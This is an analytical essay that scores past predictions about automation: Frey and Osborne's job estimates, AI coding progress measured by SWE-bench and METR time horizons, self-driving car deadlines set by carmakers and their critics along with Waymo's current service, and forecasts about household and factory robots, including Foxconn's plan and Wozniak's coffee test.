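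The economist Herbert Simon was thirty years off about computer chess, but his predictions about employment were much more accurate. In 1960 he predicted that computers would not cause mass unemployment, but would move people from factory and clerical work into jobs with more face-to-face service. Levy and Murnane judged him largely right. Although Simon overestimated what machines would soon do, he understood that an economy could automate a great many tasks and still have work for people.

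The effects of language models on employment haven't refuted him so far. Anthropic's 2026 study found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, though there were signs that employers had slowed their hiring of young people in those occupations. Estimates of what machines could do have still kept growing. The NZ Herald describes such estimates as measuring how much work technology could take over if cost were no object and automation were the only goal. In March 2023, Goldman Sachs put the figure at the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs.

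### What the authors changed their minds about

In their reappraisal, Frey and Osborne concluded that they had partly underestimated automation. They now thought that if people can do a task remotely, AI can potentially do it too. They expected work that depends on meeting in person to stay with people, because trust matters and a language model has no body. Their view of creativity changed less. They argued that AI could write another Batman plot but not *The Seventh Seal*, because it recombines existing ideas, and that no prompt would have led it to Marcel Duchamp's idea of exhibiting a urinal.

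They also wrote that jobs that depend on complex perception and manipulation remained relatively safe, "as we deemed that they were in 2013". The 2013 paper did make that claim, and its figure of 35% for plumbers fits it, but its 96% for restaurant cooks is hard to reconcile with it.

In their reappraisal, Frey and Osborne expected AI to change creative jobs more than abolish them. They compared language models to satellite navigation, which let drivers who didn't know a city compete with those who did. When Uber arrived in an American city, drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10%, according to a study Frey co-wrote. Frey and Osborne expected language models to similarly help mediocre writers and programmers undercut good ones. They cited an experiment in which programmers using GitHub's Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished a task 56% faster, with the largest gains among the less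 experienced.

### Predictions about programming

Few dated forecasts covered programming. Only two of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey, writing simple Python programs and learning to sort lists, came close to it, and none of Brundage's eleven forecasts for 2017 concerned it. The omission is odd because people who built AI regularly wrote code themselves. They may have seen programming as a tool rather than a task to automate.

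The text of Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper contradicts the table in its appendix, which gives software developers a 4.2% chance of being automated. They wrote that even the work of software engineers "may soon largely be computerisable". Programs already found bugs and tuned settings that programmers used to choose by hand. Large collections of code, they wrote, might eventually let algorithms learn to write programs to a person's specification, and these would probably come to outdo human programmers, much as automatic compilers had outdone handwritten ones. (A compiler translates code into instructions a computer can run.) This describes quite well how coding models later learned. "Soon" is too vague to score, but a reader who believed this passage in 2013 would have been much better prepared than one who believed the 4.2%. The classifier that produced that figure didn't take the passage's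 argument into account, only developers' high scores for originality.

Progress was slow until about 2020 and then very fast. SWE-bench, which Princeton researchers published in October 2023, tests whether a model can fix real problems reported in open-source software. The best model at the time solved about 2% of them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 80.9% of a checked subset. The subset is somewhat easier, but that explains little of the difference.

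METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses mostly software tasks and measures a task's length by the time it takes a skilled person. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete tasks of about five minutes half the time, so its 50% time horizon was about five minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 50% time horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The interval is wide partly because METR was running out of hard tasks. Most of the tasks used for the original measure took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*.

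*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Starting from Opus 4.5, the faster rate gives a horizon of about 49 hours by November 2026, and the slower rate gives about 15 hours. Both are longer than a working day. Coding agents, which write, run and correct code by themselves, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

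This was far beyond what Frey and Osborne expected in their reappraisal. They thought language models of the existing kind might not be able to improve much beyond GPT-4, because developers were running short of training text and might not pay for much more computing power. They allowed for "major breakthroughs", and training models on problems with checkable answers may count as one. Even so, the horizon grew about sixtyfold in the 32 months between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

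Even an agent with a long horizon can't necessarily take over a company's programming. If it succeeds half the time, someone has to find its failures, and Metavert notes that the horizon for 80% reliability is always much shorter. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, which real projects often lack. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software they knew well, with AI allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. They took 19% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer models, it had trouble recruiting because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

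## Self-driving cars: company deadlines and their critics

Researchers made few dated predictions about programming, but carmakers and technology companies made many about driving, which Levy and Murnane had thought safe from automation. A company's deadline is partly a forecast and partly a plan, so the company can miss it because the engineering was harder than expected or because it gave up. Companies missed some of the deadlines below for both reasons.

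"Self-driving" has also meant different things. On the 0-to-5 scale that engineers now use, a level 4 car drives itself within set limits, such as one city in fair weather, and a level 5 car can drive anywhere a person could. In 2015 the American road-safety agency had a scale that ended at level 4, a car that handles entire trips by itself. Elon Musk promised "level 4" on the agency's scale that year, which was much more than Ford promised in 2016 with "level 4" on the engineers' scale.

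### What the companies promised

In January 2008, CBS News' *Are You Ready For Cars Driving Themselves?* reported that General Motors expected to have driverless cars on the road around 2018. Two months earlier, six driverless cars had finished a 60-mile Pentagon-sponsored race. Another entrant had nearly driven into a building, and one had parked in the carport of a house. GM planned to start with highways and leave local streets to the driver.

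Google began its own project in 2009. Its co-founder Sergey Brin gave two forecasts in September 2012, on the day California's governor came to Google to sign a law on driverless cars. The Mountain View Voice (2012) quotes Brin as saying that people would be able to experience the technology within five years, and Chea (2012), in *California governor signs driverless cars bill*, reports that he expected it to be commercially available within ten. The two forecasts are compatible, but later articles mostly repeated the five-year one.

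Chris Urmson, who led the project, set a deadline in his March 2015 talk *How a driverless car sees the road*. He said that his elder son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to preventing it. A year later he was more cautious, and told a conference in Austin that the wait for self-driving cars might be three years or thirty, depending on where people lived, according to The Next Web's *Great Techspectations* (2016). IEEE Spectrum's *Google Self-Driving Car Will Be Ready Soon for Some* (2016) adds that he thought early versions might work only in certain places and weather, which described the later service well.

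Musk, Tesla's chief executive, became less cautious. In September 2014 he said the technology would be ready in five or six years. By December 2015 his estimate was two years, according to Korosec (2015), in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*. He allowed at least another year for regulators, and required the car to have fewer accidents than a person. In a January 2016 tweet, reproduced by Fortune (2016), he predicted that owners would be able to summon a car from across the country in two years. In October, Inverse quoted his plan for a demonstration drive from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square, with the car charging itself on the way.

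Ford and the ride-hailing company Lyft made similar predictions in the late summer of 2016. Ford said it would have a fully autonomous car, with no steering wheel or pedals, by 2021 (Durbin, 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*). *‘Driver Not Required’ by 2021, Ford Says* (Gritzinger, 2016) quotes its chief executive, Mark Fields, on mass production. Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted that most of its rides would be driverless within five years (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Lyft president predicts 'majority' of its rides will be in self-driving cars*) and all of them within ten (Engadget, 2016, *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years*).

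| Predictor and date | Claim | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM, January 2008 | Driverless cars on sale within a decade | 2018 | GM has sold hands-free highway driving since 2017, but the driver has to watch the road |
| Brin, September 2012 | People can "count on one hand the number of years" | 2017 | Paid driverless rides began in October 2020 |
| Urmson, March 2015 | On his son's licence: "committed to making sure that doesn't happen" | September 2019 | Driverless rides reached Google's home town in 2025 |
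| Musk, December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | December 2017 | Tesla first carried passengers with no supervisor in the car in 2026 |
| Musk, January 2016 | "summon should work anywhere connected by land" | January 2018 | Not achieved |
| Musk, October 2016 | Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | End of 2017 | Not achieved |
| Fields, August 2016 | "mass-producing vehicles with full autonomy in five years" | 2021 | Ford closed Argo AI, its partner on the technology, in 2022 |
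| Zimmer, September 2016 | A "fully autonomous fleet" provides most Lyft rides | 2021 | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |

At the end of 2025 a Tesla owner reported travelling from Los Angeles to South Carolina without taking control of the car. This is close to the demonstration drive Musk had promised, but the owner sat at the wheel throughout, and Musk had also promised that nobody would need to touch the car to charge it.

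### Timing ratios under two readings

Under the most generous reading, self-driving cars arrived when anyone first sold rides in a car with no driver. Google's project, renamed Waymo in 2016, opened such a service to the public around Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. Under the strictest reading, they arrive only when a car can drive anywhere in any conditions. No car can do that yet, so the ratios for this reading are lower bounds.

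| Claim | First paid driverless rides | Anywhere, in any conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GM, 2008 | 1.3 | At least 1.9 |
| Brin's five years, 2012 | 1.6 | At least 2.8 |
| Urmson, 2015 | 1.2 | At least 2.6 |
| Musk's two years, 2015 | 2.4 | At least 5.5 |
| Ford, 2016 | 0.8 | At least 2.1 |
| Lyft, 2016 | 0.8 | At least 2.0 |

The median is about 1.25 on the generous reading and at least 2.3 on the strict one. The six deadlines all fall between 2017 and 2021, although the people who set them spoke up to eight years apart. As a group, they were roughly right about when a small service would start, since paid driverless rides began in that period, but wrong about how far and how fast it would spread.

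The generous reading makes Ford's and Lyft's predictions look better than they were, since it credits the companies with Waymo's work and ignores the words "mass-producing" and "majority". As worded, both predictions set dates that were too early, and so did GM's and all three of Musk's. Brin's ten-year forecast was right if a taxi service counts as commercially available. Musk's abandoned estimate of five or six years was also about right for the industry, though not for Tesla.

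Google and Tesla differed partly over method. Tesla sold driver assistance and planned to improve it until the driver became unnecessary. Urmson compared this to practising jumping in the hope of learning to fly. In 2013 Google had lent its cars to 100 employees and told them to pay attention. One turned round at 65 miles an hour to get a laptop and a charging cable out of a backpack. Urmson concluded that drivers get less reliable as the car gets better, a problem that Human Transit's *Are Fully Driverless Vehicles Coming Soon?* calls the "ravine of distraction". Google therefore aimed to remove the driver, and it had a driverless service more than five years before Tesla. But Tesla now runs one too, so Urmson's comparison was too strong.

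### Deadlines and money

An early date helps a company recruit engineers, attract partners and sell cars. In a press release reprinted by Electrek (2016), Ford announced its 2021 target along with a $75 million investment in a maker of laser sensors and plans to double its Silicon Valley team. Lyft included Zimmer's forecast in slides inviting developers to offer their self-driving cars through its app. In the same slides, Lyft predicted a billion autonomous rides a year by 2025 and the near-disappearance of private cars from big American cities.

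Tesla had the most direct interest. On the day Musk described the drive to Times Square, the company announced that every car it was making had the hardware to drive itself (Fehrenbacher, 2016, *Tesla Says All New Cars Now Have Full Self-Driving Tech*). Buyers could pay extra for self-driving software that didn't exist yet, and the sooner they expected it, the more it was worth to them. The claim about hardware was also wrong. Tesla later replaced the computers of customers who had bought the software, and in January 2025 Musk said the replacements would need replacing too. The company still sells products before the technology is ready. In October 2026 it said customers might get its Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel, by the end of the year, although Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, points out that they wouldn't be able to use it.

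None of this shows that Musk was insincere. In the interview where he predicted two years, he also said that demonstrations are easy and finished products hard, and he mocked a rival's 2,000 lines of code as unable to cover the world's "8 billion corner cases". He understood the difficulty but still gave far too short an estimate. According to the same article, Google hoped to commercialise its technology by 2020, and it did. Google may have found it easier to name a realistic date because it funded the project from advertising revenue and had no cars to sell.

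### What the critics expected

Critics of these deadlines had a better record than the companies, mostly because they claimed less.

| Critic and date | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sebastian Thrun, January 2008 | Not confident that driverless cars would be in showrooms within a decade | Right |
| John Leonard, September 2013 | No "truly driverless taxis in Manhattan in my lifetime" | Open |
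| Lee Gomes, 2014 | The Google car needs intelligence that machines won't have "for many years, if ever" | Unscorable |
| Brad Templeton, 2014 | No cars that can drive almost everywhere this decade | Right |
| Many engineers, February 2015 | A completely autonomous car will take decades | Open |

Thrun had co-led the Stanford team that came second in the Pentagon's race, and he later started Google's self-driving car project. He thought GM's goal was technically attainable but expected regulation to be the obstacle. His doubt about regulation was justified, but GM also lacked the technology in 2018.

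Leonard, a roboticist at MIT, had also built a car for that race. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *John Leonard* (2013) gives his reasons, which included construction detours, bad weather and expensive sensors. MIT Technology Review's *Driverless Cars Are Further Away Than You Think* (2013) brought the prediction to a wider audience, and he stood by it the following year despite criticism online. It now looks doubtful, given how many other American cities have driverless taxis. He could still be right about New York for a reason he didn't give, since in 2025 the city allowed Waymo to test in Manhattan only with a trained person at the wheel. Leonard was later more cautious, saying in CarAdvice's *Autonomous cars may not come ‘in my lifetime’* that a self-driving trip from Cambridge to Boston's airport in any weather or traffic "might not" happen in his lifetime. By then he worked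 for Toyota, which wanted the technology partly to back up human drivers, so critics could have commercial interests too.

Gomes, a journalist, wrote in *Slate* that Google's car couldn't avoid potholes or drive in heavy rain or snow. Governing's *Why the Autonomous Car Might Never Happen* reprints the opening of his article, which compares the car to the Apple Newton, a failed handheld computer of the 1990s. Gomes was right that driving is complex. But six years later Google's engineers were running a taxi service with no drivers, using cars that had nothing like general intelligence. He was wrong about what everyday driving requires, at least in a city that the company has mapped in detail.

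The best forecast came from Templeton, a software engineer who had advised Google's team. Replying to Gomes in Brad Ideas' *Are today's challenges of making robocars dealbreakers?*, he wrote that the optimists and the pessimists were probably both wrong. He distinguished cars that go almost everywhere from cars that go to some places, which most of the others had not done. The engineers in the table, described by Fortune (2015), had in mind a car that could handle any traffic without human help. Some thought it might never exist unless the roads were rebuilt at great expense.

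### Driverless service in late 2026

Waymo's service was available in 14 American cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The next month it announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The best figures come from California, where companies must report their rides to the state. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, puts Waymo's September total there at 1.53 million rides, or about 357,000 a week, up 50% on a year earlier.

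National totals are estimates because Waymo doesn't publish exact fleet sizes. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) discusses Bloomberg's attempt to work them out. Four million trips a month would be more than 900,000 a week, but only about a twentieth of the billion a year that Lyft had predicted for 2025. China also has large services, and Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in the autumn of 2025.

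Tesla's robotaxi service is much smaller than Waymo's but growing fast. Its unsupervised cars had driven 380,000 miles by late July 2026 and over a million by early September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In October Musk declared victory over Waymo after Tesla drove more miles in Austin for one week, but Waymo was still driving seven times as many nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). In December Tesla announced that it had reached 10 million autonomous miles, compared with more than 200 million for Waymo. Tesla's figure may include miles driven with a supervisor, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

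The safety record is good so far. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable figures. California counts any contact, however minor, so the rate can't be compared with police statistics on human drivers. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues made a fairer comparison in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The researchers work for Waymo, and serious crashes are so rare that the 85% figure depends on a handful of them.

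Waymo's cars still drive only inside approved areas. The company stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026, and in August it had not yet started driverless tests on freeways in Dallas, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). In September it opened in Denver, where its cars will have to drive in regular snow. The economics are also unproven. In the third quarter, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the second, perhaps because the fleet had grown faster than demand.

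### Remote help

A Waymo car can send a request for help to staff in an office when its software can't determine what to do. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues that cars guided by remote staff are not what the industry promised. On this view, people at desks now do some of the work that drivers did, and counting the rides as driverless hides that labour.

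Waymo replies that its staff give advice and don't drive. If a lane is blocked, for example, the car can send pictures to a worker, who suggests a clear path. The car's software determines whether to use that path and does all the steering and braking. The company told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

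The California data partly support each side. Waymo's cars stopped for remote help 161,824 times in the third quarter, which is about 4 times per 100 rides, or once every 200 miles. A human driver who needed advice that often would seem barely competent. But one person couldn't watch 43 cars closely enough to prevent crashes, so the cars must be making split-second decisions themselves. Brooks's objection looks strongest when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights and sent more requests than staff could quickly answer, and some cars blocked the streets.

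How much this remote help matters depends on the promise. Urmson's son could have managed without a licence even if his taxi sometimes needed advice, so under the generous reading we can fairly count Waymo's rides as driverless. Musk's "complete autonomy" leaves much less room for help, and a car that may need a phone connection can't drive everywhere in all conditions.

### Rare events and the miles needed to prove safety

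In 2012 Google's cars were driving about 50,000 miles between interventions needed for safety, and Brin said this was not good enough. According to Urmson's figures, human drivers make a mistake that leads to an accident about once every 100,000 miles. The remaining failures in Google's software were the hardest to find, so it was further from finished than this comparison made it look.

If there are 1,000 kinds of strange event, and a car meets each kind once every 10 million miles on average, it will meet one of them every 10,000 miles. But a test fleet that drives a million miles a year will meet any particular kind only once a decade, so its engineers can't learn about them one by one. Urmson described a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck in circles on the road. His car had never encountered anything like it, but it slowed down and coped. In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*,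 Brooks used unusual cases to argue that fully driverless cars were much further off than many car executives thought. Simulation helps, and Google was running three million simulated miles a day by 2015, but engineers can only simulate situations they have recorded or imagined.

Deaths are rarer still, so showing that a car is safe takes even more driving. About 33,000 people a year were dying on American roads when Urmson spoke, and Americans drove about 3 trillion miles a year, a rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars were exactly as deadly, the chance of their driving n miles without a death would be e^(−λn), where λ is the death rate per mile. To be 95% confident that the cars are safer, a company needs to drive far enough without a death for this chance to fall to 5%:

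n = ln 20 ÷ λ = 3.0 ÷ (1.1 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 270 million miles

Google's dozen cars had driven 300,000 miles in about three years by September 2012. At that pace, the test, which requires about 270 million miles without a death, would have taken 2,700 years. A single death raises the requirement to about 430 million miles. If the cars are only 20% safer than people, a company needs to drive them about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of showing that they are safer. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published a similar calculation in April 2016, four months before Ford announced its deadline.

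Waymo can now drive 270 million miles in about two years in California alone. However, those miles count as a single test only if the software and the roads stay the same. A major update changes the software being tested, and a clean record in Phoenix is weak evidence of how the cars would drive in a Denver snowstorm.

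## Robots in homes and workplaces: roadmaps, promises and denials

A robot that tidies a room or assembles phones has to grip objects, move them and fit them together, which roboticists call manipulation, whereas a driverless car has to avoid touching things. Between 2007 and 2013, American researchers set targets with deadlines for such robots, Bill Gates predicted one in every home, and the manufacturer Foxconn planned to install a million. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said that no robot would ever make a cup of coffee.

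### Targets in the American roadmaps

In the summer of 2008, more than 140 people from universities, companies and national laboratories planned the future of robotics in four workshops (Christensen, *A National Roadmap for Robotics*, 2009). They presented their roadmap to members of Congress in May 2009. *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (CRA, 2009) made the broadest prediction, that within "the next decade or two" robots would affect daily life at least as much as the internet had. Nothing like that had happened by 2019. The second decade ends in 2029, so the prediction could still come true, but that looks doubtful.

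The updated edition, *A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics* (2013), has narrower targets for 5, 10 and 15 years ahead. These were partly forecasts and partly an argument for public funding. The 2009 edition had led to a federal research programme, so the contributors had some reason to be optimistic. The deadlines below are counted from March 2013.

| Target | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Drive as safely as a person in any modern town with well-lit, marked roads | 2018 | Too soon (ratio at least 2.7) |
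| Drive better than people in places such as mines | 2018 | Right for mines, where hundreds of driverless trucks were at work by then |
| Keep factory robots inside safe zones set in software, in broad use | 2018 | Probably right, since the main robot makers sold this feature |
| Drive in any city and on unpaved roads, as safely as the average car | 2023 | Too soon (ratio at least 1.4) |
| Grasp objects, and manipulate them to a limited extent, with a hand of ten or more joints | 2023 | Right, since OpenAI's robot hand turned the faces of a Rubik's cube in 2019 |
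| Set up basic assembly of a new product in one hour | 2028 | Open |
| Handle factory objects skilfully with a hand almost as sensitive as a person's | 2028 | Open |
| Drive anywhere a person can | 2028 | Open |

For the targets that were met, engineers could choose the place or the object, whereas both failed targets included the word "any". A mining company can keep people off its roads, and OpenAI's robot hand had to handle only one toy, though it often dropped it.

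The two open factory targets look difficult. When the 2016 edition came out, Christensen, who led the roadmaps, said the most advanced robots could grasp about as well as a one-year-old (I-Connect007, *New U.S. Robotics Roadmap Calls for Regulation, Research and Education*). Sanneman, Fourie and Shah (2020) still found robots far less capable than people at gripping. They also found that reprogramming a robot often took extensive programming knowledge, so factory workers couldn't easily switch it to a new product. That would have to change for a one-hour set-up to be possible by March 2028.

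Research on robot hands is also hard to organise. Brooks compares it with getting a robot to map a building while tracking its own position. Hundreds of researchers worked on that for years, and they had a well-defined problem and cheap robots for collecting data. Nobody has yet found a satisfactory mathematical definition of a good robot hand.

### A robot in every home

In *A Robot in Every Home*, Gates (2007), then chairman of Microsoft, compared robotics to the computer industry of the 1970s. He described an industry with expensive machines in factories, enthusiasts building toys, and no common software, so anyone making a new robot had to start almost from nothing. He had seen computers spread from a similar start to nearly every desk. Robot parts were also getting cheaper, with the price of a laser distance sensor falling from about $10,000 to $2,000 in a few years.

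Gates could "envision a future" in which robots were nearly everywhere, but his prediction can't be scored because he gave no date and admitted that nobody could be sure the industry would ever take off. He also quoted two forecasts with deadlines. South Korea's information ministry hoped to put a robot in every home there by 2013, which was too soon, with a timing ratio of at least 2.8. The Japanese Robot Association expected personal robots to be worth more than $50 billion a year by 2025, up from about $5 billion when Gates wrote.

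The second forecast was also too early. Rivière and Denain put the combined market for cleaning and lawn-mowing robots at about $10 billion in early 2026. Other personal robots would have to bring in about $40 billion more to reach the forecast $50 billion, and none sells on that scale. They report that the market for cleaners and mowers should double in five years. If it kept doubling at that rate, it would reach $50 billion in about 2037, which gives a timing ratio of 1.6.

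An illustration in Gates's article shows a home computer connected to five kinds of robot, which clean floors, mow the lawn, watch the house, fold laundry, and dispense food and medicine. Floor cleaners, mowers and home cameras, none of which has to pick anything up, are now ordinary purchases. Most families still can't buy a robot that folds laundry or brings lunch to a bedridden parent.

Gates expected most home robots to look nothing like people, which has been true so far. He also thought that shared software would do for robots what Microsoft's BASIC language had done for early computers. Robotics did get a common platform, the free Robot Operating System, but this didn't put a robot in every home. Unlike a word processor, which works equally well on any desk, a program for clearing a table has to deal with a different table in every house.

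### Foxconn's million robots

Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, made a much more definite promise. On 29 July 2011 its chairman, Terry Gou, told staff in Shenzhen that robots would take over simple assembly work. Foxconn had 10,000 robots in use and planned to have 300,000 the next year and a million in three years, according to a Chinese newspaper cited in International Business Times' *Foxconn plans to use 1 million robots in 3 years*. Foxconn confirmed parts of the speech but wouldn't say how much automation it was aiming for, according to domain-b's *Foxconn to deploy over 1 million robots* (2011).

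The plan was implausible from the start. Robot makers worldwide sold only about 160,000 industrial robots in 2012, and Foxconn would have needed almost twice that many in a single year. CoRo Blog's *The truth about Foxconn’s Foxbot industrial robots* describes the Foxbot, a robot that Foxconn made itself. By late 2016, two years after the deadline, the company had installed only about 40,000 robots in China, 4% of the target. Gou's date was too soon, with a timing ratio of at least 5.

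The roboticist Ren Luo doubted at the time that Foxconn would reach a million robots. In NTU-iCeiRA's *The Road to Million Army of Robots*, he argues that each industrial robot needs at least ten good engineers to design, install and maintain it, so a million robots would need ten million engineers. He was right to doubt the goal, but his figure of ten engineers per robot can't be right. Foxconn's existing 10,000 robots would already have needed 100,000 engineers, and a team that has set up one robot can set up an identical one with much less work.

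The work itself was a bigger obstacle. MIT Technology Review (2012) reported that Foxconn employed nearly a million people to assemble electronics by hand. Much of this work involves small parts and flexible cables, which bend when a robot pushes them. Even in early 2026, Rivière and Denain could find no robot that had attempted to connect all the cables inside a computer case. In one experiment, a robot succeeded every time with four kinds of rigid plug, but took 27 seconds for each. However, the Chinese battery maker CATL says the humanoid robots in its factory attach connectors on flexible cables with 99% reliability and at human speed.

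Amazon does now have more than a million robots in its warehouses, but most of them have limited autonomy. Gou had promised robots that would do assembly, which is much harder to automate than moving goods around a building.

### Fourteen tasks, five levels

Rivière and Denain's study for the research group Epoch AI is a good guide to what robots could do in February 2026. It covers robots that act without human control, which excludes most factory robots because they repeat fixed movements. The study rates each of 14 tasks on a five-level scale:

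- Early research: robots have done only fragments of the task.
- Significant limits in the laboratory: robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints.
- Validated in the laboratory: robots have most of the abilities required and are reasonably reliable in controlled settings.
- Pilot deployment: robots do real work in a limited area or role.
- Production deployment: robots do the task commercially and have proved worth the money.

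The table gives ten of the ratings.

| Task | Level | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pick varied warehouse items | Production | Amazon's Vulcan arm handles books, bottles and bags of sweets at close to human speed |
| Sort parcels on a conveyor | Validated | A Figure humanoid was over 95% reliable for an hour, but about four times slower than a worker |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated | Physical Intelligence's robot put things away and made beds in unfamiliar homes, often not at the first try |
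| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | Robots have loaded dishwashers and wiped surfaces, but none has done the whole job |
| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits | No robot has removed a bag from an indoor bin or tied it shut |
| Water plants | Significant limits | A robot did it at over half human speed, but wet the leaves and the floor |
| Insert keys and other small objects | Significant limits | Robots took three to five times as long as people |
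| Connect cables inside a computer | Significant limits | Robots have plugged in cables only where the sockets were easy to reach |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Robots have grilled meat and made a sandwich, but no general-purpose robot has made pasta or a salad |
| Assemble flat-pack furniture | Early research | A robot positioned one type of plank while a person did the screwing |

By the study's ratings, warehouse picking was the only one of the 11 industrial and household tasks that had got beyond the laboratory. All three navigation tasks (delivering food, carrying a person through a building, and inspecting things underwater) had also done so.

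Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. The study argues that this matters less than it seems because a robot can work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot working at a third of human speed does nearly seven hours of human work, close to a full shift, while one working at a tenth of human speed does only two. Slowness matters less at home, where the owner can go out while the robot works.

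The study's ratings are already dated. It rated laundry as "validated in the laboratory", but the autumn tests of Sunday's robot Memo in people's homes come close to a pilot. Robots with simple hardware have also done better than some experts expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of household challenges admits he "wildly underestimated" robots with cameras, simple grippers and no sense of touch. He had thought that a robot would need to feel force to turn a key or spread peanut butter. Physical Intelligence instead trained its robots on hundreds of human demonstrations. The title overstates the robots' success, since Rivière and Denain put the average success rate on the company's versions of these tasks at about 52%.

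Robots score lower on broader tests. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found robots failed about 88% of household tasks. That is compatible with a 95% success rate at sorting parcels, because a company demonstrating its own robot chooses the task and trains for it. The household failure rate depends just as much on which tasks the testers choose.

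### Why transfer matters more than a demonstration

Transfer is a robot's ability to cope with objects, rooms and tasks it didn't train on. Rivière and Denain consider the lack of transfer the main obstacle to wider use, and advise readers not to assume a robot has this ability unless someone has shown it. The key-turning robot, for example, succeeded with one padlocked box and one door, but in the videos it turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably learned the position of those particular locks. It might fail on another door, even though the videos seem to show a robot that can use keys.

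Physical Intelligence collected a little under nine hours of demonstrations for most of its challenge tasks. If a home robot needed nine hours for each of 20 regular chores, someone would have to spend 180 hours guiding it before it could do them all. They might have to repeat the demonstrations when the household replaced items such as saucepans. A warehouse operator can use the same nine hours of demonstrations at thousands of identical workstations. The operator can also change the building to suit the robot and have employees help it. Vulcan works in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle an item, and an employee has to bring Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads boxes, to the right place.

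So a robot that struggles to apply its skills in new settings can be profitable in a warehouse but useless in a home. If robots learn to apply their skills more widely, the market could be large. Rivière and Denain calculate that a $20,000 robot would pay for itself in about two years by replacing a cleaner who charges $175 for a weekly visit. For that, it would have to do most of the cleaner's work in a house its makers have never seen.

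Robots have made real progress, and the best ones now start from a general model, trained on large amounts of varied data, which engineers adapt to a particular task. The Toyota Research Institute compared such a model with models trained on one task each, in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. The general model did as well or better on nearly every task. Physical Intelligence trained its tidying robot in about 104 homes, and it did almost as well in new homes as a version that had been trained in them. But the company hadn't tested what happens when the dishwasher is nearly full or food has dried onto the plates, and such unfamiliar messes may be harder for a robot than a new home.

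### Wozniak's cup of coffee

Wozniak made his prediction in an interview with the Brazilian magazine IDG Now. Charcoal Design's blog post *An Unachievable Goal?* (23 July 2007) quotes him as saying "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee, never". The interview was probably out by 20 July, when the programmer Marco Arment used another line from it as the title of a post, *We will never ever have artificial intelligence* (2007).

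Taken literally, Wozniak's prediction was wrong. Robot arms have served coffee to paying customers since 2017, and in November 2025 Physical Intelligence ran a robot that made espresso drinks for 13 hours. But Wozniak had described a harder task, in which a robot would walk into a house, open the door properly, take a wrong turn, go back, find the kitchen and work out which object was the coffee machine. AI researchers later turned this into the "coffee test", in which a robot has to make coffee in an ordinary house it has never seen, with no preparation.

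Rivière and Denain didn't rate the coffee test, but their evidence covers most of its steps:

| Step | What robots had shown by February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Open the door | Several had done it in research settings |
| Find the kitchen | Moving around was a strength, though most robots worked in buildings they had already mapped |
| Fetch a mug and the coffee | Physical Intelligence's robots had moved and stored objects in unfamiliar homes |
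| Pour the water | The plant-watering robot spilled some |
| Work the machine | Coping with unfamiliar appliance controls was still an open problem |

A robot that managed each of these five steps 90% of the time would get through all of them only 59% of the time. Language models could help with the last step, since they can describe what a coffee machine looks like and what its buttons usually do. Anthropic tested language models as supervisors of a program that turns camera images and instructions into robot arm movements. The strongest models helped with tasks the program couldn't do alone, which may well include using an unfamiliar coffee machine, but supervision still made the program slightly worse at tasks it could already do.

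Wozniak's prediction is therefore "too late" if any robot that makes coffee counts, and still open if only the robot he described does. The second reading is fairer to him, but he is now more likely to be proved wrong on it soon, because robots can do some chores in unfamiliar houses.

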